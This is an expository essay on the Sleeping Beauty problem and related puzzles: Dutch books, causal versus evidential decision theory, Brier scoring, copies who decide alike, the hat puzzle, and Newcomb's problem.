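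Bradley and Leitgeb agree that Beauty can avoid a sure loss only by betting at 1/3. Suppose she loses y on heads and wins y on tails in the Sunday bet, and at each waking she risks x to win 2x on heads. Her total is 2x − y on heads and y − 2x on tails, and these can't both be negative. But they deny that this is evidence about her credence. In their Hallucination case, a bettor should bet as if heads had probability 1/3 while believing it to degree 1/2. They turn that case into Sleeping Beauty by replacing the hallucinated bet with a day of sleep and adding amnesia. The Monday bet is fair, and the Tuesday bet exists only if Beauty is going to lose it, so she should refuse both and keep her credence of 1/2.

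This reply works only if Beauty has a reason, when she wakes, to consider a bet that she isn't making now. Whether she has such a reason depends on her decision theory.

Draper and Pust have other worries about Hitchcock's argument and construct a new Dutch book to avoid them. According to Briggs, it works against anyone whose credence in heads rises to 2/3 on learning that it is Monday. Suppose, for example, that on Sunday Beauty bets £15 on tails at even money. On Monday, after the researchers tell her the day, she risks £20 to win £10 on heads, which is fair at a credence of 2/3. She loses £5 overall whether the coin lands heads (she loses £15 and wins £10) or tails (she wins £15 and loses £20).

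This Dutch book has no hidden second bet, so a Lewisian halfer can't dismiss it by saying that the number of bets depends on the coin. But it doesn't affect double halfers, because their credence in heads after learning that it is Monday is 1/2, the same as a thirder's. It therefore supports 1/3 only if we also assume that Beauty updates on the day by ordinary conditionalisation.

### Four combinations of belief and decision theory

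Frank Arntzenius pointed out in 2002 that a halfer will accept Hitchcock's waking bets only if she follows causal decision theory (CDT). Let h be Beauty's credence in heads when she wakes, and suppose a bet wins W on heads and loses L on tails.

If she follows CDT, she asks what accepting this bet would bring about. It can't change what she does at the other waking, so any loss there is the same whether she accepts now or not, and it cancels out. She accepts if

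h × W > (1 − h) × L,

and her fair betting odds match her credence.

If she follows evidential decision theory (EDT), she asks how well things are likely to go given that she accepts. She would be in exactly the same state of mind at the other waking, so accepting now is strong evidence that she also accepts then. If the coin landed tails, she should therefore expect to lose 2L. She accepts if

h × W > (1 − h) × 2L,

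and her action-guiding probability is h/(2 − h). This is 1/3 if her credence is 1/2, and 1/5 if her credence is 1/3.

| Credence in heads | Decision theory | Action-guiding probability | Winnings she needs to risk £10 | Value on Sunday of always accepting at those odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | CDT | 1/3 | £20 | £0 |
| 1/2 | CDT | 1/2 | £10 | −£5 |
| 1/2 | EDT | 1/3 | £20 | £0 |
| 1/3 | EDT | 1/5 | £40 | +£10 |

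We can compare these combinations with the ex ante best policy, the plan that looks best on Sunday. Accepting the bet at every waking has an expected value of ½W − ½(2L), which is zero when W is twice L. The best policy is therefore to bet as if heads had probability 1/3. Two of the combinations bet at these odds, one with a credence of 1/3 and the other with a credence of 1/2, so Beauty's bets alone don't reveal her credence.

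The other two go wrong in opposite directions. A halfer who follows CDT doesn't account for the extra tails bet. A thirder who follows EDT counts it twice, first by giving tails more credence because it has two wakings, and then by doubling the loss. The +£10 in her row is the value of a plan to which she is indifferent, not an advantage. She would turn down a chance to win £30 for each £10 risked, although always accepting is worth £5.

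*Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, a 2008 blog post by Schwarz, defends the halfer who follows causal decision theory. In its example, a bet costs $40 and pays $100 on heads, so Beauty gains $60 or loses $40 each time she makes it. If she bets at the other waking, she expects to lose $10 if she bets now and $20 if she doesn't. If she doesn't bet at the other waking, she expects to gain $10 if she bets now and nothing if she doesn't. Betting now is $10 better in both cases, yet always betting leaves her $10 worse off on average than never betting. Beauty is therefore in a prisoner's dilemma with herself on another day, in which betting is defecting.

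The post concludes that Beauty isn't irrational to bet, because she controls only what she does now. A commenter objected that her situation differs from a prisoner's dilemma because she cares about her winnings on both days. Schwarz replied that the payoffs already include both days. This correctly describes what CDT recommends to a halfer, but someone who thinks the bet is obviously foolish could take that recommendation as a reason to give up CDT or to stop being a halfer.

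### Dutch books against thirders

Joseph Halpern tried to construct a Dutch book against thirders instead of halfers. On Sunday, Beauty accepts a bet that wins her £15 on heads and loses her £15 on tails. On Monday, she accepts another that loses her £20 on heads and wins her £10 on tails. She loses £5 either way if she makes the second bet only once. But if the bookmaker offers it only on Mondays, and Beauty knows this, she can infer from the offer that it is Monday. Her credence in heads then rises to 1/2 and she refuses. If he offers it on both days, she wins £10 twice on tails and gains £5 overall. The scheme works only if he deceives her about when he will offer the bet, and an agent who loses money through deception need not have irrational beliefs.

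Briggs repairs the Dutch book by reducing the tails side of the waking bet and offering that bet at every waking. The repaired version works against a thirder who follows evidential decision theory (EDT).

| Coin | Sunday bet | Monday bet | Tuesday bet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | +£15 | −£20 | none | −£5 |
| Tails | −£15 | +£5 | +£5 | −£5 |

A thirder who follows EDT reasons on waking that if the coin landed tails, she will win £5 twice. She values the waking bet at ⅓ × (−£20) + ⅔ × £10 = £0, so she accepts if offered slightly more. A thirder who follows CDT counts only the £5 she can win now, so she values the bet at about −£3.33 and refuses. A halfer who follows EDT values it at ½ × (−£20) + ½ × £10 = −£5 and also refuses.

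Briggs concludes that causal decision theorists should be thirders and evidential decision theorists should be halfers, because these combinations are safe from Dutch books. This is uncomfortable if credences are supposed to be opinions about the facts. Two people with the same evidence would have to disagree about how a coin landed because they disagree about what makes an act rational. Bradley and Leitgeb would say that the safety of these combinations bears only on how to bet.

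Their safety also depends on how the bets pay. Schwarz describes a deal that Beauty can accept by saying "deal" when she wakes. If the coin landed heads and she says it, she loses $9. If it landed tails and she says it at both wakings, she gains $6, but only once. Otherwise she neither gains nor loses. Suppose she is a thirder who follows CDT, and let p be her credence that, if the coin landed tails, she says "deal" at the other waking. Saying it now is worth

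⅓ × (−$9) + ⅔ × p × $6 = 4p − 3

dollars, so she should say it if p is above 3/4. She could reasonably be that confident, since she knows that she thinks alike at both wakings. If she has also accepted a Sunday bet that wins $8 on heads and loses $7 on tails, she now loses $1 for certain. A thirder who is confident that she would refuse at the other waking does escape, because then her agreement now would gain her nothing on tails. But some causal decision theorists hold that when both expectations are self-fulfilling, she should settle on the one that looks better to her, which here is to accept.

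A halfer would turn the deal down, because even if p is 1 it is worth only ½ × (−$9) + ½ × $6 = −$1.50 to her. This time the plan that looks best on Sunday is also based on a probability of 1/2 for heads, because the deal pays once per experiment. The ex ante answer of 1/3 applies to bets that pay at each waking.

### Betting for long-run growth

In *Sleeping Kelly*, Abramowitz (2025) objects that all these arguments have Beauty maximise expected winnings. The paper illustrates the problem with a coin that increases a gambler's wealth by 50% on heads and cuts it by 40% on tails. Her expected gain is 5% per toss. But one heads and one tails together multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so if she keeps staking everything, she will almost certainly be ruined in the end.

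Abramowitz therefore has Beauty repeat the experiment many times, carrying her money over from one run to the next. On Sunday and at each waking, she can bet any fraction of it at even money, but she can't borrow, and nobody tells her how much she has. To maximise her expected wealth, she would bet everything on tails every time. Each run would then give her an equal chance of multiplying her money by eight or losing it all. Abramowitz argues that she should instead maximise the long-run growth rate of her wealth, a rule known as the Kelly criterion.

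Heads and tails come up equally often in the long run. If she stakes a fraction b on tails at each waking and nothing on Sunday, one run of each multiplies her wealth by

(1 − b)(1 + b)².

This is highest when b = 1/3, and her wealth then grows by about 9% per experiment. A thirder reasoning from a single waking chooses the same stake, because she maximises ⅓ log(1 − b) + ⅔ log(1 + b), which is one third of the logarithm of the formula above. Her plan on Sunday and her reasoning on waking therefore agree.

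The stake of 1/3 is the difference between the probabilities of tails and heads (2/3 − 1/3). Its match with a thirder's credence in heads is partly a coincidence. If tails led to three wakings, the best stake would be 1/2, while a thirder's credence in heads would be 1/4.

Sleeping Kelly proves that a thirder who accepts only bets that increase her growth rate is safe from a Dutch book, and that a halfer who does the same is not. But the halfer in the proof evaluates each bet as if it were the only one. If she assumed she would make the same bet twice on tails, she would accept the same bets as the thirder. The Sunday calculation does this, using a probability of 1/2 and counting two bets on tails. The growth criterion also reproduces the other two rows of the table above. A halfer who ignores the second bet stakes nothing, so her wealth stays the same, and a thirder who counts it twice stakes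 3/5 and grows by only about 1% per experiment. So Sleeping Kelly supports betting at 1/3, but it doesn't show that Beauty's credence should be 1/3.

Abramowitz's criticism of Hitchcock is weaker than it looks. The objection is that a rational Beauty would refuse Hitchcock's bets, because someone who keeps making fixed even-money bets eventually goes broke, and a tiny sweetener hardly helps. Whether the sweetener is enough depends on her wealth. If she has £100,000, a tenth of a penny makes up for the effect of a £10 bet on her growth rate. The growth criterion is equivalent to giving her a logarithmic utility for money, which for small stakes is almost the same as valuing each pound equally. It is also unclear why someone who goes through the experiment once should care about the growth rate over infinitely many repetitions.

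### Scoring per waking or per experiment

If betting can't determine Beauty's credence, accuracy may not either, because her accuracy depends on whether we count wakings or experiments. Suppose the researchers run the experiment 1,000 times. They will get about 500 wakings with heads and 1,000 with tails. If Beauty always gives heads a probability of 1/3, she is calibrated across the 1,500 wakings, whereas 1/2 would make her calibrated across the 1,000 experiments.

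The Brier score has the same ambiguity. Suppose Beauty reports a probability x for heads whenever she wakes. Each report scores (1 − x)² if the coin landed heads and x² if it landed tails, and lower scores are better. If we add up the scores from all the wakings, her expected total is

½(1 − x)² + ½(2x²).

The slope of this is −(1 − x) + 2x, which is zero at x = 1/3. If we instead average the scores within each experiment, the two tails reports count as one, and her expected score is

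½(1 − x)² + ½x².

The slope is now −(1 − x) + x, which is zero at x = 1/2.

| Report | Expected total per experiment | Expected average per experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.278 |
| 1/2 | 0.375 | 0.250 |

Brian Kierland and Bradley Monton argued in 2005 that both methods are defensible. Briggs extends the result to any number of wakings. Minimising the total weights each possible course of events by its Sunday probability times its number of wakings, while minimising the average leaves the Sunday probabilities unchanged.

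Briggs again makes the choice between total and average accuracy depend on decision theory. Beauty's accuracy at one waking doesn't cause her accuracy at another, so a causal decision theorist should count each waking separately and use the total. But her accuracy at one waking is decisive evidence that she is equally accurate at the other, so an evidential decision theorist should conclude that the total gives tails too much weight and use the average. This fits the Dutch book results, but it can't persuade someone who doubted that decision theory had anything to do with what Beauty should believe about the coin.

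The proof that the Brier score rewards honesty assumed that the number of graded reports doesn't depend on the outcome. If the researchers pay Beauty according to her total score, her best report may not be her credence. A thirder who follows EDT expects to make two reports if the coin landed tails, so she minimises ⅓(1 − x)² + ⅔(2x²), where x is her reported credence in heads, by reporting 1/5. A halfer who follows EDT does best to report 1/3. Someone reading the reports would mistake the halfer for a thirder and might be unable to interpret the thirder's report.

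### Updating when memory may fail

Schwarz thinks that halfers and thirders have been answering different questions. The first is how strongly Beauty's evidence supports heads when she wakes, and he thinks the answer is 1/3. Her knowledge of the set-up makes the four combinations of heads or tails with Monday or Tuesday equally likely, and being awake rules out heads with Tuesday. The second is how she should revise her Sunday beliefs, given that she may lose information along the way, and he thinks the answer is 1/2.

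Schwarz evaluates a way of revising beliefs by the expected accuracy of the beliefs it produces, calculated from Beauty's Sunday credences. If only her beliefs on Monday mattered, she would do best to wake up certain that it was Monday, with a credence of 1/2 in heads. But if the coin landed tails, she would also wake on Tuesday certain that it was Monday, so her accuracy at both tails wakings has to count. Schwarz averages the two, which gives heads-and-Monday a weight of 1/2 and each tails waking a weight of 1/4. Beauty should wake with credences equal to these weights, as Lewis said, and raise her credence in heads to 2/3 on learning that it is Monday. Adding the accuracy of the two tails wakings instead would give all three wakings equal weight, and her credence in heads would be 1/3.

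Schwarz defends averaging accuracy over copies of a person because he finds the results of adding it up implausible. In his teleportation example, Fred goes to sleep knowing that a machine will destroy his body and rebuild it on a moon, and that if a fair coin lands tails, it will also build a second copy on another moon. If Fred adds up accuracy over copies, he should wake up with a credence of 2/3 in tails, although he has learned nothing unexpected. Similarly, someone who wonders whether people constantly split into copies, as they do on one interpretation of quantum mechanics, should grow ever more confident that they do, without any evidence. If accuracy scores are positive, adding them up can also make it better to split into many people with inaccurate beliefs than to remain one person with accurate ones.

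The drawback of his view is that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 even though her evidence supports 1/3. He accepts this because he thinks rational beliefs depend on a person's past beliefs as well as her present evidence. He also accepts that a halfer who follows CDT can be exploited, and says we should expect this when the threat of memory loss keeps someone from updating ideally.

Ackermans argues against Lewisian halfers by supposing that Beauty has a lucid dream on both mornings, before the researchers would wake her. While dreaming, she has no new evidence about the coin, so her credence in heads is 1/2. She doesn't know which day it is, so she divides that 1/2 between heads-and-Monday and heads-and-Tuesday. When the researchers wake her, she can rule out heads-and-Tuesday, so her credence in heads must fall below 1/2. If she thought the two days equally likely, it falls to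 (1/4)/(3/4), or 1/3. A Lewisian halfer can reply that dreams change the problem, but must then explain why Beauty, without a dream, shouldn't adopt the credence she knows she would have had after one.

The dream argument doesn't apply to Schwarz's own version of the story, in which the researchers erase Beauty's memory only if the coin lands tails. If it had landed heads, she would remember Monday during her Tuesday dream. But Ackermans shows that the answer Schwarz's averaging rule gives depends on which days she forgets. In Lewis's version, she forgets Monday however the coin lands. If it lands heads, she next wakes on Wednesday with only her Sunday beliefs to go on, so the rule divides the weight of heads between Monday and Wednesday. Heads-and-Monday then gets a weight of 1/4, the same as each tails waking, and her credence in heads should be 1/3. In Elga's version, she also forgets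 any Tuesday waking, so the rule divides the weight of tails among three days, and her credence in heads should be 3/7. It seems absurd that her credence on Monday should depend on what she will remember on Wednesday, when she will know what day it is.

Ackermans suggests that a halfer could avoid this by averaging only over wakings that Beauty can't tell apart. This gives 1/2 in all three versions. But if accuracy is what matters, she should presumably also care how accurate she will be after someone tells her it is Monday. If she gives those later beliefs equal weight and measures accuracy by the Brier score, her best credence in heads on waking is about 0.42, between the thirder's 1/3 and the halfer's 1/2.

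## What goes wrong when many people or copies decide alike?

Sleeping Beauty's betting odds can differ from her credence because she will do the same thing at both wakings. A similar conflict can arise without amnesia, as it does for the ten people in a puzzle devised by Psy-Kosh, a user of the forum LessWrong.

### The ten deciders

The LessWrong post *Has anyone solved Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem?* describes ten people in separate rooms who all care about the same charity. An organiser tosses a fair coin. He picks one person at random to be a "decider" if it lands heads, and nine if it lands tails. He tells each person whether she is a decider, but not how many other deciders there are, and asks every decider to say "yea" or "nay". He then makes a single donation.

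| Answers | Heads (one decider) | Tails (nine deciders) |
|---|---|---|
| All say yea | $100 | $1,000 |
| All say nay | $700 | $700 |
| Deciders disagree | – | $0 |

If the ten could agree on a plan beforehand, their best plan would be to say nay, which guarantees $700, whereas yea has an expected payoff of ½ × $1,000 + ½ × $100 = $550.

Now suppose one of them learns that she is a decider. She had a 90% chance of becoming one if the coin landed tails and a 10% chance if it landed heads, so her credence in tails should rise from 0.5 to 0.9. If she assumes the other deciders will answer as she does, yea seems to be worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910, against $700 for nay. But every decider can do the same calculation, and if they all act on it, the charity gets an average of $550.

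Her credence isn't obviously wrong. In 100 runs, the coin would land tails about 50 times, producing about 450 deciders, and heads about 50 times, producing about 50. So about 90% of deciders are in runs where the coin landed tails. If someone offered her a bet on the coin that affected only her own money, she should use 0.9 as her probability of tails.

A commenter on the post imagines an outsider who opens one door at random and then answers for the whole group. She should say yea if she finds a decider and nay if she doesn't. On tails this raises 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $700 = $970 on average, and on heads 0.1 × $100 + 0.9 × $700 = $640. The overall average is $805, which is better than the $700 from always saying nay. The outsider benefits from the evidence because she makes the choice whatever she finds. In the original puzzle, only people with evidence for tails get to choose, so when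 the coin lands heads, the nine people who correctly conclude that it probably did have no say.

The figure of $910 also depends on the deciders agreeing. A causal decision theorist would treat the others' answers as fixed. Suppose she thinks that any other deciders will all say yea with probability r and all say nay otherwise. Then yea is worth 900r + 10 dollars and nay is worth 700 − 630r, so she should say yea if r is above about 0.45. Both unanimous answers are stable, since nobody would want to be the only one to deviate. Causal decision theory (CDT) therefore allows the better outcome but doesn't guarantee it. An evidential decision theorist who is sure that the others will match her compares $910 for yea with $700 for nay, and says yea.

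### Copies in green rooms

Psy-Kosh was responding to a puzzle in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Outlawing Anthropics* (2009) about copies of one person. An unknown binary digit of pi determines whether 18 copies of you wake in green rooms and 2 in red ones, or the other way round. Someone then asks all the copies in green rooms whether he should give $1 to each copy in a green room and take $3 from each copy in a red one, and he does so only if they all say yes.

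If you wake in a green room, you might be 90% confident that most of the rooms are green. Saying yes then seems to be worth 0.9 × (18 − 6) + 0.1 × (2 − 54) = $5.60 to the copies as a group. But before the experiment, the same plan is worth ½ × 12 − ½ × 52 = −$20. Yudkowsky concluded that decision systems would not want their future versions to update on "anthropic" evidence (evidence about one's own existence or place among observers). He was uneasy about giving up such evidence, because he saw no other way to reject the idea that he was a Boltzmann brain, a brain that random fluctuations have assembled with false memories.

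In a comment headed *Actually… how is this an anthropic situation AT ALL?*, Psy-Kosh replaced the copies with 20 people who each draw a marble from a bucket. The bucket holds either 18 green marbles and 2 red ones or the reverse, and everyone who draws green has to answer the question. The numbers are the same as in the version with copies, but here drawing green is uncontroversially evidence that the bucket is mostly green. If Yudkowsky's argument worked against anthropic updating, it would work equally well against updating on the color of a marble.

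### The calculator bet

The deciders share one donation. The arithmetic goes wrong in a slightly different way if each copy makes its own bet. Paul Christiano gives an example in *EDT with updating double counts* (2021). You give a mathematical statement X a probability of 1/2. A calculator that is right 99% of the time then displays "true", and someone offers you a bet that wins $1 if X is true and loses $1,000 if it is false. The break-even loss ought to be $99, so this looks like a terrible bet. Christiano shows that evidential decision theory (EDT) can recommend it under four assumptions:

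- You are impartial. You care about the total winnings of all your copies, and each dollar counts equally.
- The universe is so large that many copies of you face the same choice.
- You treat uncertainty about mathematics like uncertainty about anything else.
- You first update your credences on what you have observed, and then choose the action with the highest expected utility, given that you take it.

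Let N be the number of copies who consult a calculator about X. If X is true, 0.99N of them see "true", and if it is false, 0.01N do. Everyone who sees "true" is in your position and will choose as you do. Your updated credence in X is 0.99, so you value accepting the bet at

0.99 × 0.99N × $1 − 0.01 × 0.01N × $1,000 = $0.88N.

You would accept a loss of up to $9,801 for each $1 you could win, which corresponds to a probability of about 99.99%. But before anyone used a calculator, the plan to accept was worth

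½ × 0.99N × $1 − ½ × 0.01N × $1,000 = −$4.505N.

Of 100 copies, 99 win $1 each if X is true, and one loses $1,000 if X is false. Using the prior probability of 1/2 gives the correct break-even loss of $99.

The first calculation counts the calculator's evidence twice. Updating multiplies the odds on X by 99, because "true" is 99 times as likely to appear if X is true. Adding up the copies' winnings multiplies the odds by 99 again, because 99 times as many copies see "true" if X is true. A thirder who follows EDT makes the same mistake in the Sleeping Beauty problem.

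Christiano keeps the second step. An impartial agent whose copies choose alike has to care more about possibilities that contain more copies, and he thinks rejecting this would mean rejecting EDT. He drops the first step, updating, instead. In his view, the usual arguments for updating are about how to bet, so updating describes what a correct EDT calculation does and shouldn't be an input to it. The agent still bets at 99%. DiGiovanni (2024), in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, replies that beliefs don't need to be justified by their usefulness for betting.

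### The copies who saw "false"

One commenter on Christiano's post thinks the agent is right to accept long odds. Suppose the bet wins $10 or loses $1,000, and every copy bets on whatever its own calculator displays. Whether or not X is true, 99% of the copies win and 1% lose, for an average loss of 10 cents per copy. If only the copies who saw "true" bet, nobody loses when X is true, which the commenter counts as a real improvement.

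However, nobody wins when X is false either. At the prior probability of 1/2, each copy loses an average of 5 cents (½ × $9.90 − ½ × $10 = −$0.05). The copies lose half as much because they make half as many bets. The change is an improvement only if we already give X much more weight than 1/2, which is the step in dispute.

Another commenter thinks the agent's mistake is to ignore the copies who saw "false". They reason as she does, so if she cares about all her copies, she should count their bets as well. If her choice settles what both groups do, and each bet wins W or loses L, the total is 0.99N × W − 0.01N × L whether X is true or false. The fair odds are then 99 to 1 regardless of her credence in X, so updating does no harm. But if the copies who saw "false" aren't offered a bet, they add nothing to either total, and the agent who updates is again betting at odds of 9,801 to 1.

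According to a further comment, reinforcement learning, which trains an AI system by rewarding it for good results, could produce the same error. In the comment's example, many identical copies of a learning system are each rewarded based on the total winnings of all the copies. In each round, only the copies that saw "true" or only those that saw "false" get an offer. With 100 copies and the $1 bet, a good round gives 99 copies a reward of 99 each for betting, while a bad round gives one copy a penalty of 1,000. The rewards add up to 9,801, more than the penalty, so the copies learn to bet even though they lose money on average. This is a thought experiment, and nobody in the discussion reports having run it.

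### Buy and copy

In another case from the same discussion, an agent can manufacture its own evidence. A lottery ticket costs $10 and has a 1% chance of winning $100. The agent cares only about how much a certain charity receives, and it can cheaply make up to 1,000 copies of itself in any state of mind. It considers a plan to buy a ticket and do nothing more if the ticket loses. If the ticket wins, the agent would donate the $100 and then create 1,000 copies in exactly its present state, wondering whether to adopt the plan.

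Suppose the agent follows the self-indication assumption, a rule that favours possible worlds in proportion to how many observers in them have one's evidence. If it adopts the plan, there will be 1,001 agents in its present state if the ticket wins and only one if it loses. Given that it adopts the plan, its credence in winning is therefore

(0.01 × 1,001) / (0.01 × 1,001 + 0.99 × 1) = 0.91.

The plan seems to be worth $91 to the charity, while donating the $10 directly is worth $10. But the ticket still has a 1% chance of winning, so an agent who adopts the plan will raise $1 on average. The commenter calls this "a pretty decisive argument" against combining the self-indication assumption with EDT, but says some adjustment might rescue the combination.

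The agent goes wrong in this case because each of the 1,001 agents treats the same $100 as the result of its own decision. It doesn't add up its copies' winnings, since the copies make no bets of their own. The nine deciders likewise each treat the same $1,000 donation as the result of their own decision.

### The Puzzle of the Hats

Gamblers who pool their money can get into similar trouble without any copies. In *The Puzzle of the Hats*, Bovens and Rabinowicz (2010) describe three players who each put on a hat in the dark. A separate fair coin toss decides whether each hat is black or white. Let A be the claim that the hats are not all the same colour. A is true in six of the eight equally likely combinations, so each player's credence in A is 3/4.

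When the lights come on, each player sees the other two hats but not her own. At least one player always sees two hats of the same colour. A is then true only if her own hat is different, so her credence in A falls to 1/2. A bookmaker can apparently exploit this by selling the group a $4 bet on A for $3 in the dark, then offering to buy a single $4 bet on A for $2 once the lights are on. If several players volunteer to sell, he picks one at random.

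| | First bet | Second bet | Group's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is true | +$1 | −$2 | −$1 |
| A is false | −$3 | +$2 | −$1 |

The hat players' sure loss is surprising because they start with the same credences, update them correctly and all want to make as much money as possible for the group. It would not be surprising if they disagreed for no good reason, since David Christensen had already described a husband and wife whom a bookmaker can exploit because their credences differ.

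Bovens and Rabinowicz argue that the scheme fails because the players won't all volunteer. Suppose Alice sees two matching hats and expects the others to volunteer if they also see a matching pair. If A is true, only she sees a matching pair, so the bet will go ahead only if she volunteers, in which case the group will lose $2. If A is false, the others will volunteer, so the group will win $2 whether or not she does. The group's expected gain is therefore $1 if she stays silent and nothing if she volunteers.

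If everyone reasons this way, nobody volunteers to sell, and Alice can no longer rely on the others to make the good bet. But volunteering is then worth ½ × $2 − ½ × $2 = $0 to her, so she has no reason to switch. Nobody selling is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could do better by changing only her own choice.

The 2010 paper called this the only symmetric equilibrium. *Bets on Hats* (2011) corrects this by identifying another, in which every player volunteers regardless of what they see. Each player's choice then makes no difference, since the others would sell the bet anyway. Bovens and Rabinowicz dismiss this equilibrium as fragile. If there is even a slight chance that the others will fail to volunteer, a player who sees two different hats, and so knows that the bet will lose, shouldn't offer to sell it. They therefore conclude that the bookmaker can't count on anyone selling,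 which is enough to defeat a Dutch book.

If the bookmaker raised the price to $8/3 and every player who saw matching hats sold, the group would still lose a third of a dollar overall. Staying silent is no longer an equilibrium, because a lone volunteer can expect to win $2/3 for the group. If the players can't communicate, each should volunteer with a probability of about 0.29 when she sees matching hats. The second bet is then worth about $0.14 to the group, judged before the lights come on. If they can communicate, they should appoint one player to sell whenever she sees matching hats, which raises the bet's value to about $0.33.

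An appointed seller should act on her credence of 1/2. She sees matching hats half the time, and A is true in half of those cases, so her sales would break even at the original price of $2. Like the outsider who opens one door, she is a fixed person who acts on whatever she sees. When any player who sees matching hats may sell, the evidence determines who acts, and acting on 1/2 loses money.

Bovens and Rabinowicz apply the same reasoning to voting. Members of an expedition search a rainforest for okapis, which are hard to find but easy to recognise, and then vote on whether there are any. A majority of yes votes will release money for a study. Your vote matters only if the others are evenly split. In that case many of them probably saw an okapi, so you should vote yes even if you saw none. But if everyone votes this way, the money will be released even if nobody saw one. As with the higher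 price for the hat bet, the solution is for people who saw none to vote yes with a certain probability. People with the same goal may therefore do better by misreporting what they saw, although a lower threshold for releasing the money could make honest votes serve the group better.

### Belief, decision rule or group?

In each case, the same reasoning determines what several people do, and the number of people depends on which hypothesis is true. The table compares each person's credence with the probability that would lead the group to the best plan.

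| Case | Who has the evidence | Stake | Credence | Best number to act on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten deciders | 9 people on tails, 1 on heads | One donation | Tails: 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Calculator | 0.99N copies if X is true, 0.01N if false | One bet each | X: 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Buy and copy | 1,001 agents if the ticket wins, 1 if it loses | One donation | Win: 0.91 | 0.01 |
| Hats, if all with matching pairs sell | 1 player if A is true, 3 if false | One bet | A: 0.5 | 0.75 |

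The two numbers differ when the group shares a single stake. If the organiser instead made a separate donation for each decider, the plan to say yea would be worth ½ × 9 × $1,000 + ½ × $100 = $4,550 and the plan to say nay would be worth $3,500. These are in the same ratio as $910 and $700, the expected values calculated with a probability of 0.9, so acting on 0.9 would be correct.

Some commenters think the credence is wrong. In the exchange about marbles, one of them argues that a plan for the group should count only the event "someone got green", which is certain in advance and so isn't evidence. He gives a smaller example in which two people draw two marbles, one green and the other green or red depending on a coin toss. After a green draw, he would have the group act on a probability of 1/2 that both marbles are green, although someone holding a green marble might put it at 2/3. Psy-Kosh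 accepts 2/3 and replies that odd payoffs may change a decision "but not magically change my epistemology". This seems right, because two thirds of the people who draw green are in a game with two green marbles, and anyone who draws green should use that figure for a private bet.

*Bets on Hats* helps explain why the group can ignore evidence that its members should believe. It considers the principle that you should lower your credence now if you expect some rational, better-informed member of your group to have a lower one later. The hat players rightly violate this principle. They know while it is still dark that someone will soon have a credence of 1/2 in A, but this gives them no information about the hats. Similarly, the ten people know before the toss that someone will soon be 90% confident of tails. Bovens and Rabinowicz would restrict the principle to members who will know at least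 as much as everyone else in the group.

Others keep the credence but change the decision rule. Yudkowsky reports a suggestion from the philosopher Nick Bostrom that each copy should count only its share of the responsibility for what the group does. A decider would then value yea at 0.9 × $1,000/9 + 0.1 × $100 = $110 and nay at 0.9 × $700/9 + 0.1 × $700 = $140, so she would say nay. This calculation uses the formula for uneven stakes, with each person's share as her stake. In the calculator bet, each copy would count only its own dollar, which restores odds of 99 to 1.

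Sharing responsibility is less reliable when the choice affects how many copies there are. Suppose the lottery ticket has a 20% chance of winning. Buying and copying would then raise $20 on average, twice as much as donating the $10. But an agent who updates and then takes credit for only 1/1,001 of the prize values the plan at about 10 cents and rejects it. Using the prior probability with the whole prize gives the right answer in both versions of the lottery.

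The problem is narrower under causal decision theory. Bovens and Rabinowicz distinguish between the chance that a player's decision results in a bet and the number of bets that people like her make. If all the hat players volunteered, Alice's offer would be certain to lead to a sale if A were true, but would have only a 1/3 chance if A were false. Given that she makes the sale, A is 3/4 likely, so a causal decision theorist has reason to refuse. In the calculator bet, every copy that accepts gets a real bet. Other copies' bets give a copy no reason to change her odds unless her own choice is evidence about theirs. Bovens and Rabinowicz therefore think that Bradley and Leitgeb either confused the chance of a bet with the number of bets in the Sleeping Beauty problem or were relying on EDT.

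A third diagnosis is that the choice should be treated as the group's rather than the individual's. One commenter on the ten deciders treats all the deciders, however many there are, as a single collective. The collective always learns that it is the decider, so this gives it no reason to move its probability for tails from 0.5. Armstrong (2011) similarly bases a decision theory on links between agents' decisions. The diagnosis fits the ten deciders well, since the donation depends on what they do together and no single decider can secure the $1,000. It also explains why the same woman should use 0.9 for a private bet and 0.5 for the donation.

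The group view is compatible with keeping ordinary credences. The mistake is to combine an individual's updated credence with the whole group's payoff.

Deciding who belongs to the group is harder. The hat players pool their money but can't agree on who will sell without talking, so each has to guess what the others will do. A decider who thinks the others will say yea can't get the charity $700 on tails by imagining that she chooses for all nine. In the calculator bet, an agent who updates will accept odds of either 99 to 1 or 9,801 to 1, depending on whether she counts the bets of copies who saw something different. She should count them only if her choice is evidence about theirs.

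## Which probability matters when a choice is evidence about the outcome?

A copy that decides to bet may learn a great deal from that decision about what the other copies will do, whereas Alice learns nothing about the weather from deciding to carry an umbrella. Newcomb's problem raises the same issue with only one person choosing. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969.

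A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. The chooser can take the opaque box alone or take both. Yesterday a predictor studied her and put the million in the opaque box only if it expected her to take that box alone. It predicts correctly for 99% of people who take one box and 99% of people who take both. She knows all of this and wants as much money as possible.

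Evidential decision theory (EDT) weights each outcome by its probability given the choice:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

EDT therefore recommends taking one box. The predictor needn't even be very good, since one box comes out ahead at any accuracy above 50.05%.

Causal decision theory (CDT) starts from the fact that the contents of the opaque box are already fixed. Let p be her credence that the box holds the million. Taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever the value of p, so CDT recommends taking both.

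### Given that she does, or if she did

In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, Gibbard and Harper (1981, first published in 1978) separate two probabilities that are easy to confuse. One is the probability of the million given that she takes one box, which is 0.99. The other is the probability that she would find the million if she were to take one box. Her choice can't change what is in the box, so the second probability is p.

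Gibbard and Harper define a version of expected utility for each kind of probability. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, the version with conditional probabilities measures how good the news would be if the agent learned that she was going to do the act. The other version measures how well the act would serve her goals, and they think it should guide her.

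Everyone in this dispute can accept the 99% figure. Suppose a bystander watches 1,000 people take one box and forecasts with probability 0.99 that each will find a million. Her forecasts will be calibrated, and a two-boxer would use them to bet on what the next person finds. He denies only that the person choosing should base the choice on the same number, so more accurate forecasts would not settle the disagreement.

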